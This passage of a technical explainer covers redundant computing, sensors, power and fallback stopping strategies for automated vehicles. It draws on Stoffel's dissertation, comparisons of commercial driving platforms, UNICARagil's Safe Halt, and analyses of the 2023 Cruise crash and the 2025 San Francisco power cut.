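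Törngren and colleagues call diversity controversial for a related reason. The aviation software guideline DO-178B discourages developers from relying mainly on separately written versions for reliability, because the effect is hard to quantify. Multiplying the error rates of two networks assumes that they fail independently, which these experiments contradict. Developers therefore can't assume that two networks that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 will both miss only one in a million. They should measure how often the channels fail on the same scenes and use that figure instead.

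For the motorway car, the best use of a second, different perception channel is to check the main channel's path and bring the car to a stop, as in the doer/checker designs. A channel based on radar and lidar can detect a solid obstacle without classifying every object, so it is easier to verify than a second complete driving system, and it still covers many of the main network's mistakes. The layer-wise design is a good starting point, but its safety gate must not rely only on the main channel's object list, because it would then approve a path through any pedestrian missing from that list.

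## Sizing the computers, sensors and power supply

A backup channel needs hardware of its own, and the chips that are fast enough for large neural networks do not have the highest safety rating. Stoffel (2025), in *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles*, a dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes two chips that together form a typical driving computer:

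| | NVIDIA Orin | Infineon Aurix TC397 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity rating | ASIL B | ASIL D |
| Processor cores | 12, at up to 2.2 GHz | 6, at 300 MHz, capable of lockstep |
| Neural-network hardware | A GPU and two accelerators, 250 trillion eight-bit operations per second | None |
| Working memory | 32 GB | 6.9 MB |

Only the Orin can run perception, because the 25 million eight-bit weights in the earlier examples take up 25 MB, more than three times the Aurix's working memory.

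The Aurix achieves its ASIL D rating through lockstep. On the Orin, lockstep would require a second GPU and two more accelerators to repeat the work of the first set, making the chip larger and hotter but no faster. A large chip also has more circuits that can fail, so its checks must catch a larger share of faults to stay below the same 10 FIT limit. Carmakers therefore tend to pair two ASIL B chips and rely on ASIL decomposition.

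### Two computers and a shared spare

Some research vehicles needed ten industrial PCs for their driving software, even without redundancy. Running three copies of everything would take 30 computers, and using a four-channel aircraft design would take 40. To reduce the number, Stoffel runs each program on two computers and loads a third, paused copy onto one spare that serves the whole vehicle, for a total of 21.

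After each calculation, each computer converts its result into a hash, a short code of fixed length, and the two exchange codes. Identical results give identical codes, so the computers can compare large outputs without sending them over the network. If the codes differ, the spare resumes its paused copy of the program and runs it on recent inputs to determine which computer is wrong. The system then shuts down the faulty copy and continues with the healthy computer and the spare until it has restarted the faulty copy and handed the work back to it.

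For software that fills *n* computers, this design needs 2*n* + 1 computers instead of 3*n*. If all the software fits on one computer, both designs need three, and the only saving is the electricity the paused copy does not use. A paused program takes no computing time but still occupies memory, which becomes a limit when *n* is large. For example, a 32 GB spare that backs up ten computers has only about 3.2 GB for each.

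Stoffel tested the design with a program that calculates π and with a neural network that detects lanes, on a test bench and in a heavy long-haul truck. The routine comparison took about 2 ms for the π program at moderate data rates, and it added about 6% to the network's 90 ms in the better of two lane-detection tests. In every run of 1,000 inputs, the system found the faulty result, switched to the spare and recovered.

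The switch took up to 3.2 seconds, which is far too long. A truck at 80 km/h covers 71 m in that time, and on the 1,000 m curve from the earlier example it would cross the lane line after 1.6 seconds. Stoffel points out that Ford's hands-free system can take ten seconds to brake after a driver closes their eyes, but that system keeps steering during that time, so the comparison is weak.

Stoffel also considers a straight road where a car 50 m ahead of the truck brakes hard from 80 km/h to a standstill. The truck hits the car if it keeps its speed until perception returns, but if it brakes gently at 3 m/s² from the start, it has slowed to 45 km/h by then and can stop 4.6 m short. For curves, Stoffel suggests letting the Aurix follow the last valid path and perhaps giving it its own radar. This small fail-degraded channel would improve safety more than the spare computer during the first three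 seconds.

Much of the delay came from resuming the paused copy. The lane network reserved its GPU memory only when the first image arrived, and the copy had to process 15 stored images to catch up. Reserving the memory in advance would reduce the delay, but it would use more of the memory that all the paused programs share.

A backup that is already running avoids this delay. TTTech and Infineon claim that their fallback computer takes over within milliseconds (Butcher, 2021, *TTTech and Infineon reveal fail-operational electronic architecture*). That figure probably excludes the time needed to detect the fault.

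Stoffel's results are preliminary because each test ran only once. The design cannot yet handle programs that depend on their own earlier output, which rules out most object tracking. It also uses identical chips, so a design bug in the chip would affect all three computers. Stoffel recommends using three different chips, but this would conflict with comparing hashes, because different chips can round floating-point numbers slightly differently and one different digit changes the whole hash.

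### What one surviving chip can carry

Suppose normal perception and planning use 80% of each of two identical chips. If both chips run copies of the same software and one fails, the other continues at 80%. However, duplication uses up half the computer's capacity, so a developer who wants larger networks has a strong incentive to give each chip different work. The combined load is then 160% of one chip's capacity, so if one chip fails, the other cannot run all of it.

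If one chip fails, a sensible load limit for the other is 90%, which leaves some time for checks and retries. The rough estimates for each option assume that a chip draws 30 W when idle and 100 W at full load, and that price and power rise in proportion to speed. On these assumptions, the pair draws 172 W in normal driving.

| Option | Extra power in normal driving | Extra cost of chips | Perception after the fault |
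|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips with idle reserve | 47 W | 78% | Full, with the survivor at 90% |
| A third chip that shares the work | 30 W | 50% | Full, with two survivors at 80% |
| A small backup network on both chips, using 10% of each | 14 W | None | Reduced, available from the next frame |
| Half the frame rate | None | None | Complete but slower, with the survivor at 80% |
| Dropping less important tasks | None | None | Depends on what the developer drops |

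**Idle reserve** requires chips that are 1.6/0.9, or 1.78, times as fast. Electricity is a minor part of the cost, since 47 W adds up to about 200 kWh a year in a robotaxi that drives 12 hours a day. Heat is a bigger problem, because the surviving chip gives off 165 W instead of 109 W after the fault, and its cooling has to handle that on the hottest day.

Adding a third chip reduces the spare capacity needed, because two chips keep working if one fails, instead of only one. But the developer has to divide the software so that any two of the three chips can run it, and then test all three pairs.

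Halving the frame rate lengthens reaction time. One chip needs 53 ms to process a frame that two chips finished in 27 ms, and at 130 km/h the car travels 2.4 m between frames instead of 1.2 m. Waiting for three bad frames in a row would take 200 ms instead of 100 ms. A network trained on 30 frames a second may estimate speeds badly when it receives 15, so the developer has to test or train it at the lower rate.

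Dropping tasks requires a list of priorities. The 160% might consist of 50% for the forward view, 40% for the sides and rear, 30% for prediction and planning, 25% for signs, traffic lights and mapping, and 15% for recording and displays. The forward view, prediction and planning together take 80%. The remaining 10% is enough to run the side and rear views at only a quarter of their normal frame rate. This may be enough for a stop in the lane, but it is a poor basis for changing lanes towards the shoulder.

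All five options fail if the surviving chip first has to load the software. Reading a 500 MB network from storage at 1 GB/s takes half a second, which is the entire time budget on the motorway curve. Both chips must therefore hold the emergency software in memory, and Stoffel's results suggest that the software should also have processed at least one image before a failure occurs.

For the motorway car, the small backup network is the best value. The car needs only 20 to 30 seconds of degraded perception after a fault, so there is little reason to pay for full performance. A small network can also differ from the main one, which makes the two less likely to fail on the same inputs.

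### What two computers still share

A second computer adds little protection if one broken part can disable both. The sensors and their cables are the most obvious such parts. In Stoffel's first lane-detection test, both computers received images from one source. The second test used two cameras, but a single PC handled both. A car can avoid sharing a part in this way by sending each camera's signal to both computers, or by connecting different sensors to each computer. Connecting different sensors is cheaper, but if a computer fails, the car also loses that computer's sensors. The forward camera and the forward radar should at least be on different computers.

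Duplicating the data also takes a lot of bandwidth. Twelve cameras that each produce 100 MB per second generate 1.2 GB per second in total, which nearly fills a 10 Gbit/s automotive Ethernet link (1.25 GB per second). A second copy needs a second link. Stoffel's computers communicated through a single network switch, whose failure would have cut them off from each other. Stoffel suggests connecting the computers in a ring, so that data can travel the other way round if a cable breaks.

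The computers need a common time to combine measurements from different sensors. If a timestamp is wrong by 50 ms, the position of a vehicle approaching at 36 m/s is wrong by 1.8 m. A shared clock is therefore a single point of failure, but separate clocks can also cause problems. In Stoffel's second lane-detection test, the two computers' timers were slightly out of sync, and the average wait for a comparison rose from under 6 ms to as much as 14 ms. The best arrangement is a common clock with a local one as a fallback. A local clock that drifts by 50 parts per million is only 1.5 ms off after 30 seconds, which causes a position error of about 5 cm at motorway speed.

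The car needs two power supplies, each able to support a complete path from sensor to wheel. If a computer and its sensors need 200 W and the steering and brakes average 1,100 W, a 30-second stop uses about 11 watt-hours, a few per cent of what an ordinary car battery holds. Supplying enough current is harder than storing enough energy, since 1,300 W at 12 V is more than 100 A. An old battery can hold enough energy and still be unable to deliver that current, so the car must test it under load.

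The two supplies also need a switch that separates them when one has a short circuit. Without it, a damaged cable on one side can pull down the voltage on both. Even a dip of a few milliseconds can restart a computer, and the restart takes seconds. A capacitor that stores one joule can run a 100 W computer for 10 ms while the switch opens.

A cooling failure leaves more time to respond. If the coolant pump stops, a 100 W computer on a one-kilogram aluminium plate warms by only about 3 °C in 30 seconds and 33 °C in five minutes, even if no heat escapes. One pump may therefore be acceptable for a car that stops promptly, but not for one that drives on to the next exit. The two computers need separate enclosures so that a leak can't spray coolant onto both.

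Steering and braking must also keep working after a failure, and the connections matter as much as the number of motors. Suppose a car has two computers, two steering motors and two power supplies, but the second computer can command only the first motor. If the first supply fails, the first computer and the first motor lose power. The second computer and the second motor still work, but the car cannot steer because that computer cannot command that motor. The designer should check that each supply powers a computer and a motor that the computer can command, or let both computers command both motors. Brakes need the same check. Many cars can build up brake pressure with either an electric booster or the stability-control unit, but these provide redundancy only if they have separate supplies and either computer can command a working one.

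### Commercial platforms

Driving computers from different companies are hard to compare, because most companies advertise redundancy in more detail than they document it.

#### Waymo

*A look under our trunk* (2026) is Waymo's first public description of the computer in its driverless cars. Waymo compares the computer to two independent engines that normally "operate as one unit running full parallel workloads". If one engine has a fault, the other takes over. The computer uses the vehicle's liquid cooling system. Its custom chips together perform over 1,000 trillion operations per second and process raw data from the cameras, lidar and radar.

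"Full parallel workloads" could mean that each engine runs a complete copy of the software, so either one has enough capacity to continue alone. It could also mean that the engines divide the work, as the phrase "as one unit" suggests. The remaining engine would then have the 160% problem. Waymo does not disclose how heavily it loads each engine, how it detects a fault, or how long the takeover lasts. It also does not mention separate power supplies or coolant pumps. If both engines use the same custom chip, a bug in its design could disable both.

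#### Tesla

Tesla presented its HW3 computer in 2019 as two identical chips on one board, each able to drive the car if the other failed. It is unclear whether the chips still run as redundant copies.

Electrek (2026) quotes Elon Musk on an upgrade to HW3's successor, AI4, which would double the memory to 32 GB per SoC, "so 64 gigabytes total". This implies that AI4 has two SoCs. Musk's use of the total is weak evidence that the chips divide the work, since two full copies of the software would each have only 32 GB, but people also quote totals for redundant systems. Electrek also reports that since January 2026 some cars have had a computer that Tesla has not formally announced and that appears to have three chips. The third chip could be a spare or could add speed.

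The answer matters most for the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

HW3 also has a design fault that a second chip cannot fix. Musk described it at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, according to an Electrek report cited by the news digest AIAIAI.FYI in *Self-driving & robotaxis*. 凤凰网's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) gives a fuller account in Chinese. HW3 was supposed to have a third of AI4's memory bandwidth but has only about an eighth. Musk blamed another company's component design in the chip's network controller. He did not name the supplier or say when Tesla discovered the problem.

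凤凰网 reports that AI4's bandwidth is 224 GB per second. An eighth of that is 28 GB per second, about 40% of the 68 GB per second that Tesla published for HW3. At 30 frames a second, the chip can move about 0.9 GB of weights and activations per frame with 28 GB per second of bandwidth, compared with 2.3 GB at 68 GB per second.

About four million cars have this computer. The fault slows the chips but doesn't make their output wrong, so it does not by itself stop a car, and a driver supervises these cars. But an engineer who used the published bandwidth to calculate the workload one chip could handle after the other failed would have overestimated it by a factor of about 2.4. The only safe way to find that capacity is to switch off one chip and measure what the other can handle.

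The repair also shows why shared hardware faults are expensive. Musk had already said in April that HW3 could not support unsupervised driving and that memory bandwidth was the "chokepoint". According to Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla*, he proposed replacing the computers and cameras at small factories in major cities. By December, WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) was reporting that he had raised the possibility of a discount on a new car for people who had bought the self-driving software.

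Tesla's next chip, AI5, should enter volume production in the second quarter of 2027 with about ten times the computing power of AI4, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). The increase will make redundancy easier only if Tesla leaves some of that computing power unused.

#### NVIDIA and Mobileye

NVIDIA supplies chips and reference designs, so much of the redundancy depends on the carmaker. NVIDIA's Hyperion 10 design, announced in October 2025, has two Thor SoCs, the generation after Orin. A carmaker could use the second as a backup or as extra capacity, so a car "built on Hyperion" may not be able to keep driving on one chip if the other fails. A buyer should ask for the load on each chip.

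Mobileye's "True Redundancy", described earlier, keeps a camera channel separate from a radar and lidar channel, but two separate models of the surroundings can run on one board with one power supply. An assessor would need to see which chip and which power supply each channel uses.

#### Truck and Chinese developers

The American truck developer Kodiak announced in January 2024 that its driverless truck had duplicated steering actuators and power supplies, and three brake actuators. Chip makers leave these parts to others. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Kodiak published a new 42-page safety report in early December 2026 and will not begin driverless motorway runs until its safety case is complete.

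The Chinese carmaker Xpeng has said its own Turing chip now powers every car it sells. Using one chip simplifies software and testing, but it exposes Xpeng to the problem Tesla has with HW3, because a design fault would be in every car.

#### The platforms compared

The last column of this table is inferred from each design, because none of the companies publishes a list of faults that its vehicle cannot survive.

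| Platform | Documented | Advertised or unclear | Fault that could still stop the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Two computing units and liquid cooling | Seamless takeover, with no time or capacity given | A design bug in a chip that both units use |
| Tesla HW3 and AI4 | Two chips | Whether one chip can still drive alone | Loss of either chip, if they divide the work |
| Paired NVIDIA Orins (Stoffel) | ASIL B rating and measured switching times | Readiness for a production vehicle | Failure of the network switch |
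| NVIDIA Hyperion 10 | Two Thor chips | Whether the carmaker uses one as a backup | Loss of either chip, if they divide the work |
| Mobileye | Separate camera and radar-lidar channels | Separate computers and power for the channels | Loss of a computer or supply that both channels use |
| Kodiak | Safety report | Duplicated steering and power, three brake actuators | A defect shared by the duplicated parts |
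| Xpeng | One type of chip in all its cars | Any backup for that chip | A design bug in the chip |

A buyer could answer many of these questions with a test-track demonstration. The car drives through a curve at its highest approved speed with all its normal software running, and an engineer cuts the power to one computer. The engineer then repeats the test for the other computer and for each power supply, network switch and coolant pump. The tests will show whether the remaining hardware has enough capacity and can still send commands to the brakes and steering, but they will not reveal a shared design bug.

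## Designing the fallback and the stop

When a backup computer takes over from a failed one, the car still needs a path to follow, so the designer has to prepare several responses, from driving on more slowly to braking without any view of the road.

### The possible responses

The times below are for the motorway car in the earlier calculation, apart from the drive to a depot, which is illustrative.

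| Response | What the car must still perceive | For how long | What makes it unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at reduced speed | Everything the route requires, at shorter range | 20 minutes to a depot | A second fault when no backup is left |
| Leave at the next exit | Lanes, the exit, traffic on all sides, signals at the end of the ramp | 5 minutes for 5 km | Slow driving among fast traffic |
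| Pull onto the shoulder | The lane ahead, gaps beside the car, fast traffic behind, anything on the shoulder | 23 seconds, plus any wait for a gap | A missed motorcycle, or a person standing on the shoulder |
| Stop in the lane | The lane and obstacles ahead | 9 seconds | Traffic from behind, or a stop inside a level crossing |
| Brake along a stored path | Only the car's own motion | 9 seconds | Anything that enters the path after the computer stored it |

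The robotaxi company Cruise had a similar ladder of "degraded states", described in an investigation report it released after a serious crash (Cruise, 2024). With a minor malfunction, the car kept working until the end of its shift. With a tolerable malfunction in a safety system, it could finish its trip under stricter limits and then return to base. If a malfunction put its ability to drive at risk, it pulled over. If it lost part of its main driving function, a secondary function slowed it gradually while steering it clear of places such as junctions. If it lost the whole main function, it stopped quickly in its lane.

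After losing one of its two perception channels, a car on a motorway should not finish its trip, but a city taxi ten minutes from its depot might if another backup still works.

The car may also have to change its response partway through a manoeuvre. ISO's standard on minimal risk manoeuvres covers which changes between types of stop are allowed. A sensible rule would let the car abandon a pull-over and stop in its lane if it loses its side view, but would not let it start a lane change without that view.

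Reschka and Maurer, cited by Ackermann, argue that a stopping place is safe only if other road users can see the vehicle from far enough away, and that the vehicle must not block emergency services. Even a spot on the shoulder can fail this test if it is just beyond a crest. *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, by García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, considers safe harbours and emergency refuge lanes, which road builders could provide for safe stops. Until these places are common, the car has to look for a good spot itself, which it can do far better before a fault than after one.

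### Storing a path before the fault

Safe Halt is built on this idea. It comes from UNICARagil, a German research project that developed four driverless prototypes for city streets, and it is the emergency-stop function in the Level 4 example that Stolte and colleagues used for their taxonomy. Ackermann describes how it works:

1. While everything is healthy, the planner computes the normal trajectory and also an emergency path from the car's current position to a stopping place. Each point on the path has a position, a heading and a maximum speed.
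2. Safe Halt stores the newest emergency path.
3. A monitoring function keeps estimating what the main system can still do. If that is too little to continue the trip, control switches to Safe Halt.
4. Safe Halt turns the stored path into a timed trajectory for the motion controller. Its own sensors, which serve no other purpose, check the path for obstacles. Safe Halt may drive more slowly than the stored speeds or stop early, but it may not drive faster or leave the path.
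5. The car brakes quickly to a creep speed, follows the path to its end and stops gently. A remote operator can then take over.

The stored path contains speeds but no times. If it specified where the car should be after three seconds, a short wait for a pedestrian would make the rest of the plan useless.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when its main perception fails, and its stored path ends in a lay-by 131 m ahead. Braking at 4 m/s² to a creep speed of 5 m/s takes 2.5 seconds and 25 m. The car then covers 100 m at creep speed in 20 seconds, and a gentle stop takes another 2.5 seconds and 6 m. The manoeuvre lasts 25 seconds, but the car loses almost 90% of its kinetic energy in the first 2.5 seconds. This is why Ackermann wants a low creep speed, though not so low that the car surprises the traffic behind it.

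#### What the path cannot handle

A pedestrian steps onto the road 30 m ahead just after the computer has stored the path. A car that follows the path without obstacle detection hits the pedestrian after 3.5 seconds at 18 km/h. A car with working obstacle detection keeps braking instead of levelling off at the creep speed, and stops after 28 m.

If the pedestrian steps out only 15 m ahead, the blind car hits them at 37 km/h. The car that detects the pedestrian and brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second still hits them, but at 23 km/h.

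An older system, also called Safe Halt, had no perception while stopping. It was meant for a slow, unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) describes how that vehicle, if it failed to stop, could enter the neighbouring lane or hit a vehicle standing on the shoulder. Stopping without perception was reasonable at very low speed, but it would be a poor choice for a city taxi.

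Ackermann describes a planner that computes every movement nearby road users could make and keeps the emergency path clear of all those movements. This protects only people the main system had already detected, and not, for example, a child who was behind a parked van. The prediction also gets worse the longer the manoeuvre lasts.

A stored path has other limits as well:

- **The car cannot steer around anything.** If a delivery van has parked across the path, Safe Halt stops behind it, wherever that is.
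- **The path may already be wrong.** Safe Halt does not check whether the path is drivable. If detecting a fault takes 100 ms, the newest path may come from perception that was already faulty, so the computer should also keep an older one from before the suspect frames.
- **The car's estimate of its own position drifts.** The 0.3-degree heading error from the motorway example would put the car about 26 m off course after 5 km. A stored path can therefore get a blind car to a stop, but not to the next exit.
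- **The steering and brakes must still work.** Safe Halt only supplies a trajectory, so it cannot help if the actuators lose power. Ackermann mentions a different design for that case, which calculates a suitable brake pressure in advance and applies it if the electrical system fails.

Before using an older path, the computer has to confirm that it still fits the current situation. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) includes such a test for when the planner runs out of computing time: it can reuse part of its previous solution if the car is still close enough to that solution and the solution meets the safety limits. The planner can also use the latest safe path from the current attempt, or a separate plan that brings the car to a halt.

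The stored speeds should not require the hardest possible braking either. *HALO* (2025), a safety architecture for racing cars, normally responds to a fault with a gradual stop. It uses an emergency stop only as a last resort, because locked wheels can make a fast car spin. Anti-lock brakes reduce that risk in an ordinary car, but a driver behind it still needs time to react.

Ackermann's reference implementation met its requirements in the test cases, and Ackermann recommends validating the concept in public traffic next. The prototypes were intended for city driving, and the project limited their tests to daylight without rain, snow or fog. The results are therefore little evidence of how the system would perform on a wet motorway at night. Safe Halt does nothing during normal driving, so the car has to monitor it continuously for latent faults. If Safe Halt fails, the main system must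 end the trip and stop the car without it.

### How much the car must still see

The backup needs to detect an obstacle early enough for the car to stop. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking and *a* the deceleration, the required range is

range = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², this is 7.5 + 28.1, or about 36 m.

| Speed | Range needed |
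|---|---|
| 18 km/h (5 m/s) | 6 m |
| 36 km/h (10 m/s) | 18 m |
| 54 km/h (15 m/s) | 36 m |
| 80 km/h | 73 m |
| 130 km/h | 181 m |

A backup range of 73 m, instead of 181 m, can be enough for the motorway car if the main sensors were working until the fault. A 181 m range would make the backup almost as capable as the main system. The car takes about four seconds and 119 m, including the delay, to slow from 130 to 80 km/h, and during that time it is too fast to stop within the backup's range. However, the main system had found the first 181 m clear just before the fault. The remaining danger is that something enters that stretch during those four seconds, such as a car changing lanes. Vehicles moving in the same direction leave more room to brake than a stationary obstacle does.

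#### Frame rate and missed frames

Half a second is enough time to detect an object with a slow camera and build up brake pressure. At ten frames a second, a camera captures an object that appears just after one frame in the next frame, 100 ms later, and a second frame confirms it after another 100 ms. If processing takes 100 ms and the brakes need 200 ms to build up pressure, the total is 500 ms.

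Tripling the frame rate would shorten the required range at 15 m/s by only 2 m. Slowing from 15 to 10 m/s shortens it by 18 m, so with a small computer, lowering the speed helps much more than raising the frame rate. The specification needs some margin for missed detections. Three missed frames in a row add 0.3 seconds, or 4.5 m, which raises the required range from 36 to 40 m.

#### Sensors and object classes

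A backup that only has to stop the car has to detect whether something solid is in the car's path or moving towards it, but not whether that object is a pushchair or a shopping trolley. Detecting obstacles without classifying them makes the network smaller and avoids some errors, since an object that fits no class is still an obstacle. Classification does help with prediction, because a person at the kerb may step out, unlike a post. Driving at creep speed partly makes up for losing that information. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s from 3 m beside the path takes two seconds to reach it, and a car at 5 m/s can stop in 1.75 seconds.

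Ackermann's design combines long-range sensing with short-range sensing all round the vehicle, and the dissertation documents a radar and ultrasonic sensors. Radar alone would be risky in a city, because many automotive radars have difficulty telling a stationary obstacle from a manhole cover or a sign. For a city car, a reasonable first specification is:

| Property | Requirement up to 54 km/h |
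|---|---|
| Sensors | A forward radar and a forward camera or lidar, with their own computer and power supply |
| Object classes | Obstacle or free space, and whether the obstacle is moving |
| Area | The stored path plus 3 m on each side |
| Range | 40 m |
| Frame rate | 10 per second |
| Duration | 30 seconds |
| Added for a pull-over | A view to the side and behind |

#### When a lidar loses some of its beams

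A sensor can also fail partially, and the speed can then follow what is left. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically and its software needs four beams on an object to detect it. For a child 1.1 m tall, the results are:

| Beams still working | Detection range | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79 m | 83 km/h |
| Every second one | 39 m | 57 km/h |
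| Every fourth one | 20 m | 39 km/h |

This lidar is fail-degraded as long as the car detects the loss and slows down. If the car keeps driving at 83 km/h with half the beams, the fault is unsafe. The calculation also assumes that the missing beams are evenly spread. If a fault blanks out everything to the right of the car, slowing down will not help the lidar detect a cyclist there, so another sensor has to cover that side.

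### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for Cruise, the car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds it started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact.

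Exponent found no contributing hardware or software fault. The car's collision software had located the impact incorrectly. Just before the car hit the pedestrian, only her raised leg was in view of the relevant lidar sensors, so the software placed her beside the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error made the software reject its position.

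The manoeuvre worked much as its designers intended, but the system chose it using a mistaken description of the scene. A second identical computer would have made the same choice from the same data. A hardware fault could cause a similar error by removing a person from the object list just before the fallback logic reads it, so perception checks have to cover the data used to choose a stop as well as the data used for normal driving.

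Two simpler functions did better than the classification. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car braked before the impact because it detected occupied space ahead, even though it had lost track of the pedestrian. This supports using a backup that detects obstacles without classifying them. The second function, a wheel-speed check, ended the dragging by putting the car into a degraded state after one rear wheel had turned differently from the others for long enough. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). The check needed no understanding of the scene, but it took about four seconds from when the car moved off.

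Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. The staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. A rule to stay stopped after hitting anything that might be a person would have given them time to look.

Such a rule would also make the car block a lane after hitting a traffic cone. That is clearly acceptable on a city street with a 25 mph limit. But on a motorway, a car that a lorry has scraped may be in more danger if it waits in its lane. The rule for motorways should depend on whether a person could be under or next to the car, and if the sensors can't determine that, the car should not move.

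### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply.

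Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars. SFCTA also reports at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car manually.

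According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and warns that its records are incomplete. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service at about 5:55.

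No chip failed here either. Waiting when unsure was reasonable for a single car, but hundreds of cars were unsure for the same reason and relied on the same team. Redundant computers inside each car would not have helped. A bad software update or a shared chip defect could stop a fleet in the same way, and those cars might be unable to drive on even after the team answered.

Cars that stop together can also trap each other. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately.

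The long delays also affect where a car should stop. Under the earlier rule, a 20-second drive to the shoulder could be up to 45 times as risky per second as standing in the lane for 15 minutes. If recovery takes 40 minutes, the factor rises to 120. An operator that is slow to recover its cars therefore needs cars that can leave the lane by themselves.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

Remote staff can either assist the car or drive it. In remote assistance, the car keeps driving itself and a person responds to its queries. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes Waymo's "fleet response" agents in this role. In remote driving, a person controls the car's movement. UNICARagil's operators could either send the car a path or use a steering wheel and pedals in a control room.

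Remote help cannot replace onboard perception in the first seconds after a fault. The car in the motorway example leaves its lane after 1.2 seconds, while Cruise's staff needed up to five seconds to connect. Remote help is useful once the car has stopped, for example to decide whether it may move again, talk to the police or send a recovery crew.

Remote staff also need a view that does not depend on the component that failed. UNICARagil's operators saw a digital representation of the surroundings as the car's sensors detected them. If the perception software missed a pedestrian, a picture built from its output would omit the pedestrian too. Cruise's staff had camera video, and one of them reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet. A remote operator should therefore get raw images from a camera connected to the computer that is still working.

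The connection itself may fail. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). How the car should respond depends on the connection's purpose. In *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), a remote-driving concept, the operator is responsible for safety, so the car stops automatically if it loses the network completely. It prepares a new stopping manoeuvre at every time step, much as Safe Halt relies on a fresh emergency path. The racing cars in *HALO* drive themselves, so they can wait 25 seconds for a lost race-control signal to return before stopping, long enough to cross known dead zones.

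#### When many cars ask at once

Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff it has per car, and declined to at a city hearing in March 2026. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 remote staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 2,400 an hour. If 829 cars each send one request an hour, the staff are busy about a third of the time.

Suppose a power cut makes every car send a request after six minutes of driving. The team still answers only 2,400 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer about every 21 minutes, driving for six of those minutes and standing still for about 15. Doubling the team would cut the wait to a little over four minutes.

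Reducing the number of requests is the better fix, because a larger emergency could overwhelm any affordable team. Waymo has since introduced a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. Both changes address power outages, and an earthquake or a faulty map update would produce different requests.

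A more general protection is to give every request a time limit and a default action. If nobody answers within 30 seconds, a car waiting at a dark signal could treat the junction as a four-way stop or, if its confidence is still too low, turn away from the junction and park. After a possible collision with a person, the car should instead stay where it is, however long the queue. The designer therefore has to choose a default for each type of request and confirm that the car can carry it out without a network.

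San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and to test those plans with the city in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on-road ones. One useful exercise would be to disconnect a few dozen cars from their remote staff at the same moment and count how many are still blocking a lane ten minutes later.
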